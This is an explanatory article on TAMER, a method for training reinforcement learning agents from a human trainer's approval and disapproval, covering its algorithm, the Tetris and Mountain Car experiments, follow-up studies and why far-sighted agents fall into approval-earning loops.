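# TAMER: Teaching a Learning Agent by Human Approval and Disapproval

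## The training problem and the TAMER algorithm

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for teaching a computer program a task through a person's approval and disapproval. The person, called the trainer, watches the program act and presses one key after good moves and another after bad ones. The program learns from these key presses to predict how the trainer would rate each available move, and it makes the move with the highest predicted rating. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced the method in *TAMER* (2008) and described it in full in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

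### Reinforcement learning in brief

TAMER uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with programs making a series of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task.

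Knox and Stone worked with two tasks, Tetris and Mountain Car. In Tetris, four-block pieces fall onto a grid ten squares wide and twenty high, and any row that fills up disappears. The agent chooses each piece's final resting place, not the individual shifts and turns that a human player makes. An episode is one game. In Mountain Car, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to reach the top of one of them. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither, and an episode is one drive to the hilltop.

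An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns from environment reward (R), a score that a programmer has built into the task. In Tetris the score is the number of lines cleared. In Mountain Car it is −1 for every time step, so a quicker drive scores better. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and a discount factor (γ), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts:

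return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, when it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a reason to reach it sooner. Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 myopic because only the immediate reward affects what it does.

Learning from environment reward is slow largely because of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. A checkers program that gets no reward until the game ends has to estimate how much each move contributed to the result. It can do this by trial and error, but it may need hundreds or thousands of games.

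### Learning when mistakes are expensive

Training episodes do almost no harm in a simulator but can do a great deal on a road. Knox and Stone open with the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. Faster computers don't help much. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a robot that acts ten times a second needs just as long to gather ten thousand samples whatever processor it has. That is about 17 minutes of acting in the real world, where mistakes can cause physical damage or lose money.

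The reward for some tasks is also hard to write down. The 2008 paper mentions driving, where the car should stay on the road and avoid obstacles while going fast. But people can usually recognise good driving. They can even judge tasks they couldn't do themselves, such as flying a helicopter, which gives feedback an advantage over methods that need a person to demonstrate the task.

Knox and Stone formalized this as the shaping problem. An agent receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action at each. A trainer who understands some measure of performance watches the agent and occasionally sends a positive or negative number, the feedback (h), that correlates with the trainer's opinion of what the agent has just done. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this information alone.

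Knox and Stone deliberately left the environment's reward out of the learning task. A standard reinforcement learning task is called a Markov decision process, or MDP, and they write their version as MDP\R, meaning an MDP without the reward function R. They still used R to score their agents, but the agents never received it. The trainer therefore has full control. A trainer who rewarded the agent for losing at Tetris would get an agent that loses, provided the agent's model could represent that behaviour.

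Knox and Stone take the word "shaping" from animal training, where it means rewarding successively better attempts at a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it often means adding a helpful extra signal to the environment reward, which TAMER does not do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes TAMER as "reward replacement".

### The algorithm, step by step

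A TAMER agent learns a feedback model, written Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. The plain H stands for the trainer's real pattern of feedback, and the hat marks the agent's estimate of it. In the version that Knox and Stone tested, the model is a weighted sum. The agent describes each state and action with a list of numbers called features (f), multiplies each feature by a weight (w) and adds up the results. All the weights start at 0. The agent then repeats the following loop once per time step:

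1. Read h, the total feedback that the trainer has given since the previous time step.
2. If h = 0, leave the model alone and go to step 5.
3. Compute the error for the action just judged: error = h − Ĥ(s, a).
4. Adjust every weight: new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature.
5. Observe the new state, calculate Ĥ for every available action and take the action with the highest value.

The step size (α) is a small number that controls how much one signal can change the model. Because step 4 multiplies by each feature's value, features that were large in the judged action receive a large share of the correction, and features that were 0 receive none.

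Step 2 is important because the trainer's silence is ambiguous. The trainer may be indifferent to the action, but may also have looked away, or left because they were satisfied. If the agent treated silence as a rating of zero, the error would be −Ĥ(s, a), so each unwatched action would move the prediction for that action towards 0, and a well-trained agent would slowly lose its training once the trainer left.

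In the Tetris experiments, the trainer pressed "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, and could press several times to make a signal stronger. The trainer rated each placement while the next piece was falling. Knox and Stone noted in 2008 that, because of this small lag, the agent could repeat a bad move once before the first disapproval of it reached the model.

### Two updates in Tetris

This example uses a simplified Tetris agent with only two features, the change in the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them in the same column) and the change in the height of the tallest column. The real agent used 22 features, including the height of each column and the differences between neighbouring columns, and also measured how they changed from just before a placement to just after it. The step size here is 0.1, at least ten times what Knox and Stone used, to make the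 arithmetic easy to follow.

| Placement (holes, tallest column) | Ĥ before | Feedback h | Error | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | (−0.2, −0.1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | +2 | +2.1 | (−0.2, 0.11) |

The agent begins by making two holes and raising the tallest column by one, and the trainer disapproves. Both weights become negative, and the holes weight moves twice as far because its feature was twice as large. The agent now predicts −0.1 for a placement of (0, 1) and −0.2 for a placement of (1, 0), so it would choose to build upwards rather than leave a hole, as most Tetris players would.

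It then plays (0, 1), and the trainer, pleased to see no new holes, presses the approval key twice. The prediction was −0.1, so the error is 2.1. The holes feature was 0 for this placement, so only the column weight changes, rising from −0.1 to 0.11. The agent has wrongly learned that tall columns earn approval. It now predicts 0.11 for a placement that raises the tallest column by one and 0 for a placement that changes neither feature.

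More feedback can correct this. Suppose the agent next raises the tallest column by three without creating new holes, and the trainer gives −1. The prediction was 0.33, so the error is −1.33, and the column weight falls to about −0.29. In the full agent, part of the misplaced praise would also have gone to the other features. Still, the trainer gives only one number for the whole move, and the feature values determine how much that number changes each weight.

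### Why this is supervised learning

Supervised learning fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled for whether they show a cat. TAMER treats training as a supervised learning problem in which each example is an action taken in a particular state, and the label is the trainer's feedback. In 2008 Knox and Stone described actions that received no feedback as unlabelled samples.

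This works only if the trainer's signal already reflects an action's future effects. A checkers teacher may frown at a move that loses no pieces because the teacher expects it to cause problems later. Knox and colleagues conjectured that trainers generally judge this way. If they do, the agent doesn't need to work out which earlier actions caused later outcomes. It can choose the action with the highest predicted immediate reinforcement from the trainer, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The design depends heavily on this conjecture, and in 2009 the main evidence for it was that the Tetris agent had learned well.

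The model doesn't have to get the trainer's numbers right. It only has to put the actions in the right order:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If Ĥ ranks every pair of actions in every state the same way H does, an agent that follows Ĥ behaves exactly like one that follows H. This helps because a small step size and a short training session may leave Ĥ's predictions well short of the trainer's real values.

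Knox and colleagues also tried a model that rated only states, rather than actions in states, but it produced "no appreciable learning". They reasoned that such a model would need the trainer to communicate a correct ranking of all possible states, whereas a model of actions in states only has to rate the best action in each state highest.

### Exploring without random moves

Reinforcement learning agents usually take some actions at random, since an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. TAMER agents mostly choose greedily instead, taking the action with the highest prediction, and the trainer makes them explore. Each time the trainer disapproves of an action, its prediction drops, until another action has a higher prediction and the agent tries that one. All predictions are equal at the start, and the 2008 agent broke ties at random.

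Knox and Stone included a tactic based on this in their instructions to Tetris trainers. They suggested that if the agent wasn't doing what a trainer wanted, the trainer should give negative feedback more often and positive feedback less often until the desired action appeared, then reward it heavily.

The tactic fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists, and Knox and Stone accept that such cases call for another form of exploration. One or two strongly negative signals early in training can also make an agent avoid an action altogether. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER to train a wheeled robot called Nexi and pulled its predictions towards 0 to prevent this.

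### Trainers who raise their standards

A trainer's feedback on the same behaviour probably changes over time, unlike labels in supervised learning, which normally stay fixed. Knox and colleagues illustrate why with a dog that is learning to touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for walking up to the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, the owner saves the big rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up, so walking up to the wall earns less and less.

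In 2009 this was a conjecture, with some support from Cobot, an earlier software agent that had received less feedback from people as it learned what they liked. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) later provided direct evidence. The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it behaved passably for every group. The first step of the third episode was the same for all groups, but its average rating was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. So people were at least partly rating improvement, and H depends on the agent's past behaviour as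 well as its current behaviour.

Knox and Stone therefore used learning methods that update a little with each new signal and let recent signals outweigh old ones. Both the weighted sum and a neural network do this. The model can then follow a trainer whose standards drift, but the error formula still has a more awkward problem. Suppose the model predicts +4 for an action and the trainer, who now takes the action for granted, gives it a single +1. The error is −3, so the update makes the agent less likely to repeat the action even though the trainer approved of it.

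MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. They used bursts of rapid reward to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects together, it correctly stayed still. But after they gave it one ordinary reward for staying still, it drove forward.

### Turning Sarsa(λ) into TAMER

Anyone who already has a working reinforcement learning agent can convert it to TAMER with a few changes. Knox and Stone published a recipe online that starts from Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from environment reward. Sarsa(λ) keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of each action, and after every step it computes the error

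r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. It also keeps what are known as eligibility traces. As *Autonomous Reinforcement of Behavioral Sequences in Neural Dynamics* (2012) explains, these let each error update a limited history of earlier actions along with the latest one, and λ controls their strength. The recipe has six steps:

1. Set γ to 0.
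2. Make action selection fully greedy, with no random moves.
3. Replace the environment reward r with the trainer's feedback h.
4. Make no update when h = 0.
5. Remove the eligibility traces by setting λ to 0.
6. Consider lowering the step size to 0.01 or less.

Setting γ to 0 and replacing r with h reduces the error to h − Q(s, a), which is TAMER's error, and Q becomes a feedback model. The usual algorithm multiplies the traces by γλ at each time step, so setting γ to 0 already clears them, and the fifth step mostly makes this explicit.

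Knox and Stone recommend starting the agent with features that already work for the task, scaled to similar ranges, and a model that generalises broadly to unfamiliar states. They also recommend letting the trainer see what action the agent is taking, since feedback gets worse when the trainer can see only the results. The algorithm as it stands suits tasks with a time step of about a second or longer.

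### Credit assignment in fast tasks

Tetris meets that last condition, but Mountain Car doesn't. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it takes several more actions before a trainer can see something, judge it and press a key. The agent therefore has to do some credit assignment, but it searches less than a second of history instead of a whole episode.

Knox and Stone handle the delay with probabilities. They assume that each signal refers to one particular time step and that the trainer's reaction time follows a known distribution f. The credit for a time step is the probability that the signal was about that step. If the step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, then

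credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

which is the area under the distribution between those two times. The credits for all the steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car they used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. That treats every delay in the range as equally likely and rules out anything faster or slower. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so the height of the distribution is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If the signal arrives just as a time step ends, the calculation goes like this:

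| Time before the signal (seconds) | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 (seconds) | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results into a single list of features, and runs the ordinary update on that list.

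For example, a car might have one feature for accelerating right and one for accelerating left. It accelerates right for two steps and left for the next two, and then the trainer presses the approval key once. The blended features are 0.75 for right and 0.25 for left. With weights at 0, a step size of 0.1 and h = +1, the weight for right rises by 0.075 and the weight for left by 0.025. Most of the credit goes to the correct feature if the trainer meant to praise the acceleration to the right. But a trainer with unusually quick reactions may have meant to praise the switch to the left, in which case most of the credit goes to the wrong feature, and only repeated feedback at other moments will distinguish the two.

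The choice of distribution is partly guesswork. Knox and colleagues first proposed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, because it resembled reaction times measured in a psychology experiment on visual search. For Nexi, they used a range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and a slightly different algorithm. They divided each signal among the recent actions and counted each share towards that action's own label, whereas the 2009 version blends the features into one example.

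All of these distributions assign credit only to past actions, but trainers sometimes react to what they expect the agent to do next. A person who sees an agent walking towards a cliff will object before it falls. Knox and colleagues thought that agents would eventually benefit from applying such feedback to upcoming actions, but they saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions. For Mountain Car, they instructed trainers not to give feedback on anything that hadn't happened yet. A trainer who forgets and presses the disapproval key just before the car makes a wrong turn lowers the rating of whatever the car was doing up to 0.6 seconds earlier.

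## The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments and later tests

Knox and Stone published their Tetris results in 2008. Their 2009 paper repeats that data and adds the Mountain Car experiment. TAMER agents learned Tetris far faster than most earlier programs but stopped improving at a low score. In Mountain Car, they were only modestly faster than a well-tuned standard algorithm.

### Tetris

Nine people trained the Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the agent's features or how it learned. The 22 features came from earlier Tetris research, so the agent began with a useful description of the board but no information about which features were good or bad.

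Each recorded run lasted ten games. In the third game, the nine trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, which works out to 593 lines in total. Feedback increased until that game and then fell steeply. Most trainers had stopped training by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

From the sixth game, most agents played with fixed weights, and their scores varied with the pieces they happened to get. Game 9 has the highest average, but one agent cleared 809 lines in it, which contributes about 90 lines to the nine-game average. The game 3 average also covers only nine games, so another group of trainers could have produced quite a different number.

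Knox and Stone set their result beside scores from other researchers' papers:

| Method | Average lines at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| CE+RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

RRL-KBR and policy iteration estimate the long-term value of positions or moves. CE+RL and the genetic algorithm are policy search methods, which choose a set of weights, play many games with it and use the scores to choose the next set. The best of them played as many as 500 games before an update, so a score of about 0 at game 3 means only that the method hadn't started learning.

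The table omits the result closest to TAMER's at game 3, from a version of RRL-KBR that cleared about 42 lines to TAMER's 66. The RRL-KBR researchers rejected that version because it had lost its skill by the fifth game and eventually played worse than random. TAMER's main advantage was that it seemed to keep what it had learned, but the evidence for this is thin. Most trainers stopped giving feedback once the agent played well enough, so Knox and Stone based the claim on an agent that one of them had trained for longer.

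The row for policy iteration doesn't match the paper's text. The row lists about 0 lines in the third game and 1,500 games to reach several thousand lines. According to the text, the method started from hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines, and it reached several thousand after about 50 games. If the text is right, TAMER cleared roughly twice as many lines as policy iteration at game 3 but far fewer by game 50, though policy iteration had the benefit of the hand-coded weights.

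Knox and Stone ran one comparison algorithm themselves, a Sarsa(λ) agent that learned from lines cleared. It reached only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games, while TAMER reached about twice that within three games.

The figure of three games also leaves out the trainers' preparation. They completed two practice runs before the recorded one and received advice on strategy, and Knox and Stone's instructions let them practise for as long as they wanted. There was also a prize for the best-trained agent, a choice of Russian vodka or dinner. If the agent were a robot that could break, practice games would risk as much damage as recorded ones. Still, a person who has learned to train once could then train many agents, so it would be unfair to count all of the practice against a single agent.

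TAMER compares much less favorably on final scores, as the genetic algorithm's best average is almost 9,000 times as high. Some of the stronger programs used the same kind of weighted sum as TAMER, so the form of the model alone doesn't explain the gap. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was TAMER's small updates with a fixed step size. Sarsa(λ) also learns this way and does badly at Tetris.

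They also suggested that a weighted sum might be able to pick excellent moves without being able to reproduce a trainer's ratings. Policy search only needs weights that lead to good play, whereas TAMER finds its weights by fitting the ratings. They tested neither explanation. Two years later, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone described an improved agent whose final scores were five to ten times as high, but they called this figure anecdotal and gave no data for it.

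### Mountain Car

The Mountain Car comparison is fairer because Knox and Stone ran both algorithms themselves. They gave Sarsa(λ) the same type of features and model as the TAMER agent and tested it in two versions. Sarsa-3 used the settings that earned the most total environment reward over three episodes, and Sarsa-20 used those that earned the most over twenty. They found these settings by varying one at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating this at least fifty times.

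Nineteen people, four of them without a computer science background, trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. Knox and Stone told the trainers to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, and warned them that reaching the hilltop wasn't good enough by itself. Each person then trained three agents for twenty episodes apiece. The first agent was for practice, and the published averages combine the second and third.

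On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than Sarsa-3 throughout the run. They beat Sarsa-20 for about the first five episodes and then performed about equally well. Because of this early lead, TAMER stayed ahead in cumulative reward for the whole run, so its agents used fewer time steps in total.

Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results over all three runs, including the two used to compute the averages, so luck probably exaggerates the difference a little. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

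TAMER's twenty episodes don't include the practice run or the time spent driving, and Sarsa's don't include the episodes used for tuning. An untuned Sarsa(λ) agent might have done much worse. But someone who already had good settings could get most of TAMER's benefit without a trainer, since Sarsa-20 caught up after five episodes. Knox and Stone described the results as less dramatic than those for Tetris.

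### Adding environment reward

Trainers make mistakes, get bored and accept mediocre play, while environment reward defines the task exactly. An obvious way to raise TAMER's low final scores is to learn from feedback first, then use environment reward to improve on what was learned. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) called this TAMER+RL and tried eight ways of doing it.

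Sarsa(λ) learned for 500 episodes with help from one of two finished feedback models, which stayed fixed. The models came from two of the nineteen people who had trained Mountain Car agents, the best trainer and one near the middle of the group. The table compares total reward over all 500 episodes with that of the best version of Sarsa(λ) alone. Q is Sarsa's estimate of an action's long-term value, and Ĥ is the feedback model.

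| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds it to the environment reward, with a shrinking weight | Better |
| 2 | Adds it to the list of features | Worse |
| 3 | Trains Q to match it before learning starts | No consistent gain |
| 4 | Adds a fixed multiple of it to Q everywhere | Better |
| 5 | Adds TAMER's preferred move as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
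| 6 | Adds it to Q only when choosing an action, with a shrinking weight | Best |
| 7 | Sometimes lets TAMER choose the action, less and less often | Second best |
| 8 | Rewards moves into states where it predicts high feedback | Little effect |

The most successful methods steered the agent towards the trainer's preferences and gradually reduced that influence. In methods 1, 6 and 7, the influence of the feedback model shrank by 2% after each episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes. The agent could therefore start with the trainer's advice and later learn to improve on it. With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone in total reward and in final performance. With the best trainer's model, only methods 6 and 7 collected more total reward than TAMER alone.

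The starting values of Q also made a large difference. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every action started with a value of 0. This is optimistic in Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point at every step, so the values can only fall. When the feedback model steered the agent towards good actions, the values of those actions fell first, and the bad actions it hadn't tried were left with higher values. Knox and Stone avoided this by starting the values at about −120, roughly the score of a decent run, so that the values of good actions could rise above the rest.

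To check whether Sarsa(λ) needed more time, the researchers ran it alone for 1,000 episodes. With the low starting values, nearly all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes still finished with better performance than it reached after 1,000. But for each method that needed a setting, they had tried four to six values and reported the best, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would with a setting chosen in advance. They used only two trainers' models and one task. They chose Mountain Car because it was the only task where both TAMER and this kind of reinforcement learning were known to work, so the experiment didn't address the very large gap in final Tetris scores.

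In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) let the agent learn from human feedback and the environment's reward at the same time. A trainer could step in at any time, and the feedback model had more influence in situations like those where the trainer had recently given feedback. Two of the researchers were the trainers. In each of 120 sessions, they trained the agent for ten episodes, starting either at the beginning or after 20 or 60 episodes of ordinary learning.

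Action biasing (method 6) beat Sarsa(λ) alone at every starting point. Method 1, which adds predicted feedback to the reward, helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and didn't recover for about 100 episodes. Under method 1, Sarsa(λ) adds up predicted feedback over the future, while action biasing uses it only to choose the next action.

### Less practised trainers

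The original Tetris experiment had only nine trainers, who were well prepared. For *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues recruited university undergraduates in 2012 and gave them only a short practice period. The researchers used a Tetris agent with 46 features and limited the feedback on each placement to between −4 and 4. To measure what an agent had learned, they froze its weights at regular intervals and had it play 20 games.

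In the researchers' first experiment, 27 people knew that they were teaching an agent, while 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. The researchers had wondered whether people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent seemed good enough. Knowing this made no detectable difference to the amount of feedback or the agent's final performance, and for both measures the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect by more than four to one.

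Eight of the 27 people who knew they were teaching (about 30%) trained agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game. Many of these agents averaged less than one line, even though they had more than twice as many features as the original agent. Knox and Stone report these failures in a note to a later analysis, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, which also reuses the Mountain Car logs.

The second experiment, with 79 people, produced a similar split. Late in training, 23 agents cleared between 0 and 1 line per game and 47 cleared more than 100, while only two cleared between 5 and 20. An average describes these results poorly because hardly any agent is near it. The failures in this experiment are harder to interpret because 60 of the agents were designed to make bad moves. For 30 trainers, the agent chose worse moves whenever they gave less feedback. Another 30 had agents whose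 bad moves depended on someone else's feedback, which separated the effect of bad moves from the effect of the agent responding to its trainer. The remaining 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent.

Knox and colleagues expected the misbehaving agents to attract more feedback and learn more. Across all trainers, the groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and the ordinary agents learned significantly better. Among people who had trained reasonably good agents, those whose agents responded to them gave more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the extra feedback didn't improve performance. The researchers suggested that the bad moves might have given the agent practice at distinguishing mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to distinguish the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers might also have given worse feedback.

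### Keeping trainers engaged

Showing trainers useful information is a less annoying way to hold their attention. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues added a bar chart above the Tetris board. One group saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, another saw how uncertain the agent was about each move, and a control group saw no chart. The researchers analysed data from 51 people, who could train online as often as they liked for a week.

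| Compared with no chart | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more | 128% more |
| Pieces placed during training | 565% more | 274% more |
| Feedback key presses | 165% more | 390% more |
| Final lines per game | 1,241.8, or 34% more | 645.1, or 30% fewer |

The control group's agents averaged 926.5 lines. The effects on engagement are large, and all but one are statistically significant at or near the 5% level (for pieces placed with the uncertainty chart, p = 0.076). The differences in final score are not significant (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). Li and colleagues state in their abstract that performance information improved the agents. Their data are compatible with that claim, but also with the charts having no effect on learning.

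The researchers' explanation for the uncertainty group's low scores is still plausible. The agent's certainty about a board depended on how closely it resembled boards on which the trainer had already given feedback, so any key press could lower the uncertainty bar, whether or not the judgement was sound. People in this group spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including ones with tall stacks in the middle, which probably taught the agent little about good play. The researchers compared this to the management saying "you get what you measure".

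In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, a longer version of the study, Li, Whiteson and colleagues also looked for links with personality. Among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who described themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). But this was one of 24 correlations, of which one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

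The control group also used plain TAMER, but its score was about 14 times the 65.89 lines of the original experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because this group had the 46-feature agent and up to a week to train it, but it makes it unlikely that human feedback itself kept the original scores low. The best program in the 2009 comparison still scored more than 600 times as high as the control group.

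In the largest of these studies, 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam trained agents to play the platform game Infinite Mario. Li, Hung and Whiteson listed 209 adults and 352 children in an early report. Some trainers saw how their agent compared with other people's, and some were told that their facial expressions would help to train it. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, found that competition with other trainers significantly improved the agents' learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most. Telling trainers about facial expressions made agents trained by female participants perform worse, especially when the trainers were girls under 13.

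Li and colleagues report p-values for these effects but not their sizes, and in a study this large even a small effect can be statistically significant. They do show that TAMER can work in a more complicated game and with museum visitors as trainers. But all four groups trained TAMER agents, so the study did not test whether TAMER learns Infinite Mario faster than an algorithm that uses the game's own score.

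## Why the agent ignores future approval

Knox and Stone set TAMER's discount factor to 0 on the assumption that trainers already consider an action's long-term effects when giving feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could treat feedback as reward and add it up over future moves, but in 2009 they considered this needless computation because the feedback model already ranks the actions.

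In 2012 Knox and Stone found that an agent that looks far enough ahead may never finish the task. This is a stronger reason to avoid looking ahead than the argument above, which implies only that it would waste effort.

Other researchers had also made their agents short-sighted, apparently without noticing the pattern. Most earlier systems that learned from human feedback used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, which is low for reinforcement learning. One, a controller for a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and counted for about 13% of its value (0.99²⁰⁰).

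### How approval can trap an agent

People who train agents usually give more approval than disapproval. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers, and found that 45 of the 46 gave more positive than negative feedback, while the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines approved more than they disapproved. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal with a different kind of agent. In the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals.

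Counting future approval causes trouble in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, because the approval ends too. Suppose an agent is ten steps from the goal and expects +1 for each step. It could instead walk round a loop where the trainer praises half the steps and ignores the rest, for an average of 0.5 a step. Walking the loop forever is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, which comes to 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ).

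| Discount factor (γ) | Value of looping forever | Value of ten approved steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | no upper limit | 10 |

A positive circuit is a loop that earns net approval each time round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent should keep looping even though the trainer likes every step towards the goal twice as much as the average step of the loop. To make the agent head for the goal instead, the trainer would have to press the approval key about 45 extra times on the final step. At γ = 1, no number of presses would be enough.

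Programmers often avoid the problem when they write a reward function. Mountain Car's environment reward, for instance, penalises every time step, so going in circles only lowers the total reward. Trainers could likewise give only disapproval, but this works only if every possible ending is a good one. Knox and Stone ruled it out because they wanted an algorithm that didn't require this knowledge about endings in advance.

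### Two tests of the discount factor

In their first test, Knox and Stone took a finished feedback model from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used its predictions as the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ). They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, ran each agent for 4,000 episodes, and ended any episode that reached 400 time steps.

With γ = 1, all 19 models eventually produced the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the hilltop before the cut-off, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though it did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each one repeated a circuit.

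Only the discount factor changed in this test, so the feedback can't explain the difference between the agents. But the trainers had given that feedback to myopic agents. Someone training a far-sighted agent may notice it circling and respond differently.

To address this, the second test had people train agents that already used the discount factor under study. The task was a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route from start to goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone analysed data from 42 online participants, with seven to ten at each of five discount factors. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

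The agents used an algorithm that the researchers later named VI-TAMER. It learns a feedback model in the usual TAMER way, then works out the long-term value V of every square by repeating this update:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the square that action a leads to. When γ is 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER behaves like an ordinary TAMER agent. VI-TAMER has to know in advance where each action leads. It updated all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so its plans reflected the trainer's latest feedback and slow learning was unlikely to explain a failure.

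Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with γ = 0 were much more likely to reach the goal five times than agents with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), and more likely than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44). The experiment is good evidence against a discount factor near 1, but it doesn't establish that 0 is better than a moderately low value.

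Trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor, γ. Everyone who trained an agent at γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any agent that did.

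This adaptation usually wasn't enough to prevent positive circuits. Knox and Stone searched the 42 finished feedback models and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them, including half of the models from trainers whose feedback was mostly negative. Many of the agents with positive circuits still learned the task, because a circuit does no harm to an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead to value it.

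### Letting the task continue

Looping is worth more than reaching the goal only because approval ends when the agent reaches the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) changed this by making the maze a continuing task. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start, and approval during the next trip counted towards the value of finishing the current one. In the example above, repeatedly walking to the goal at γ = 0.99 is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice the value of looping.

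If a generous trainer adds a constant c to every signal, every plan in an endless task with discount factor γ gains c ÷ (1 − γ), so the ranking of plans stays the same. In a task that ends, the same constant favours the plan that takes longest.

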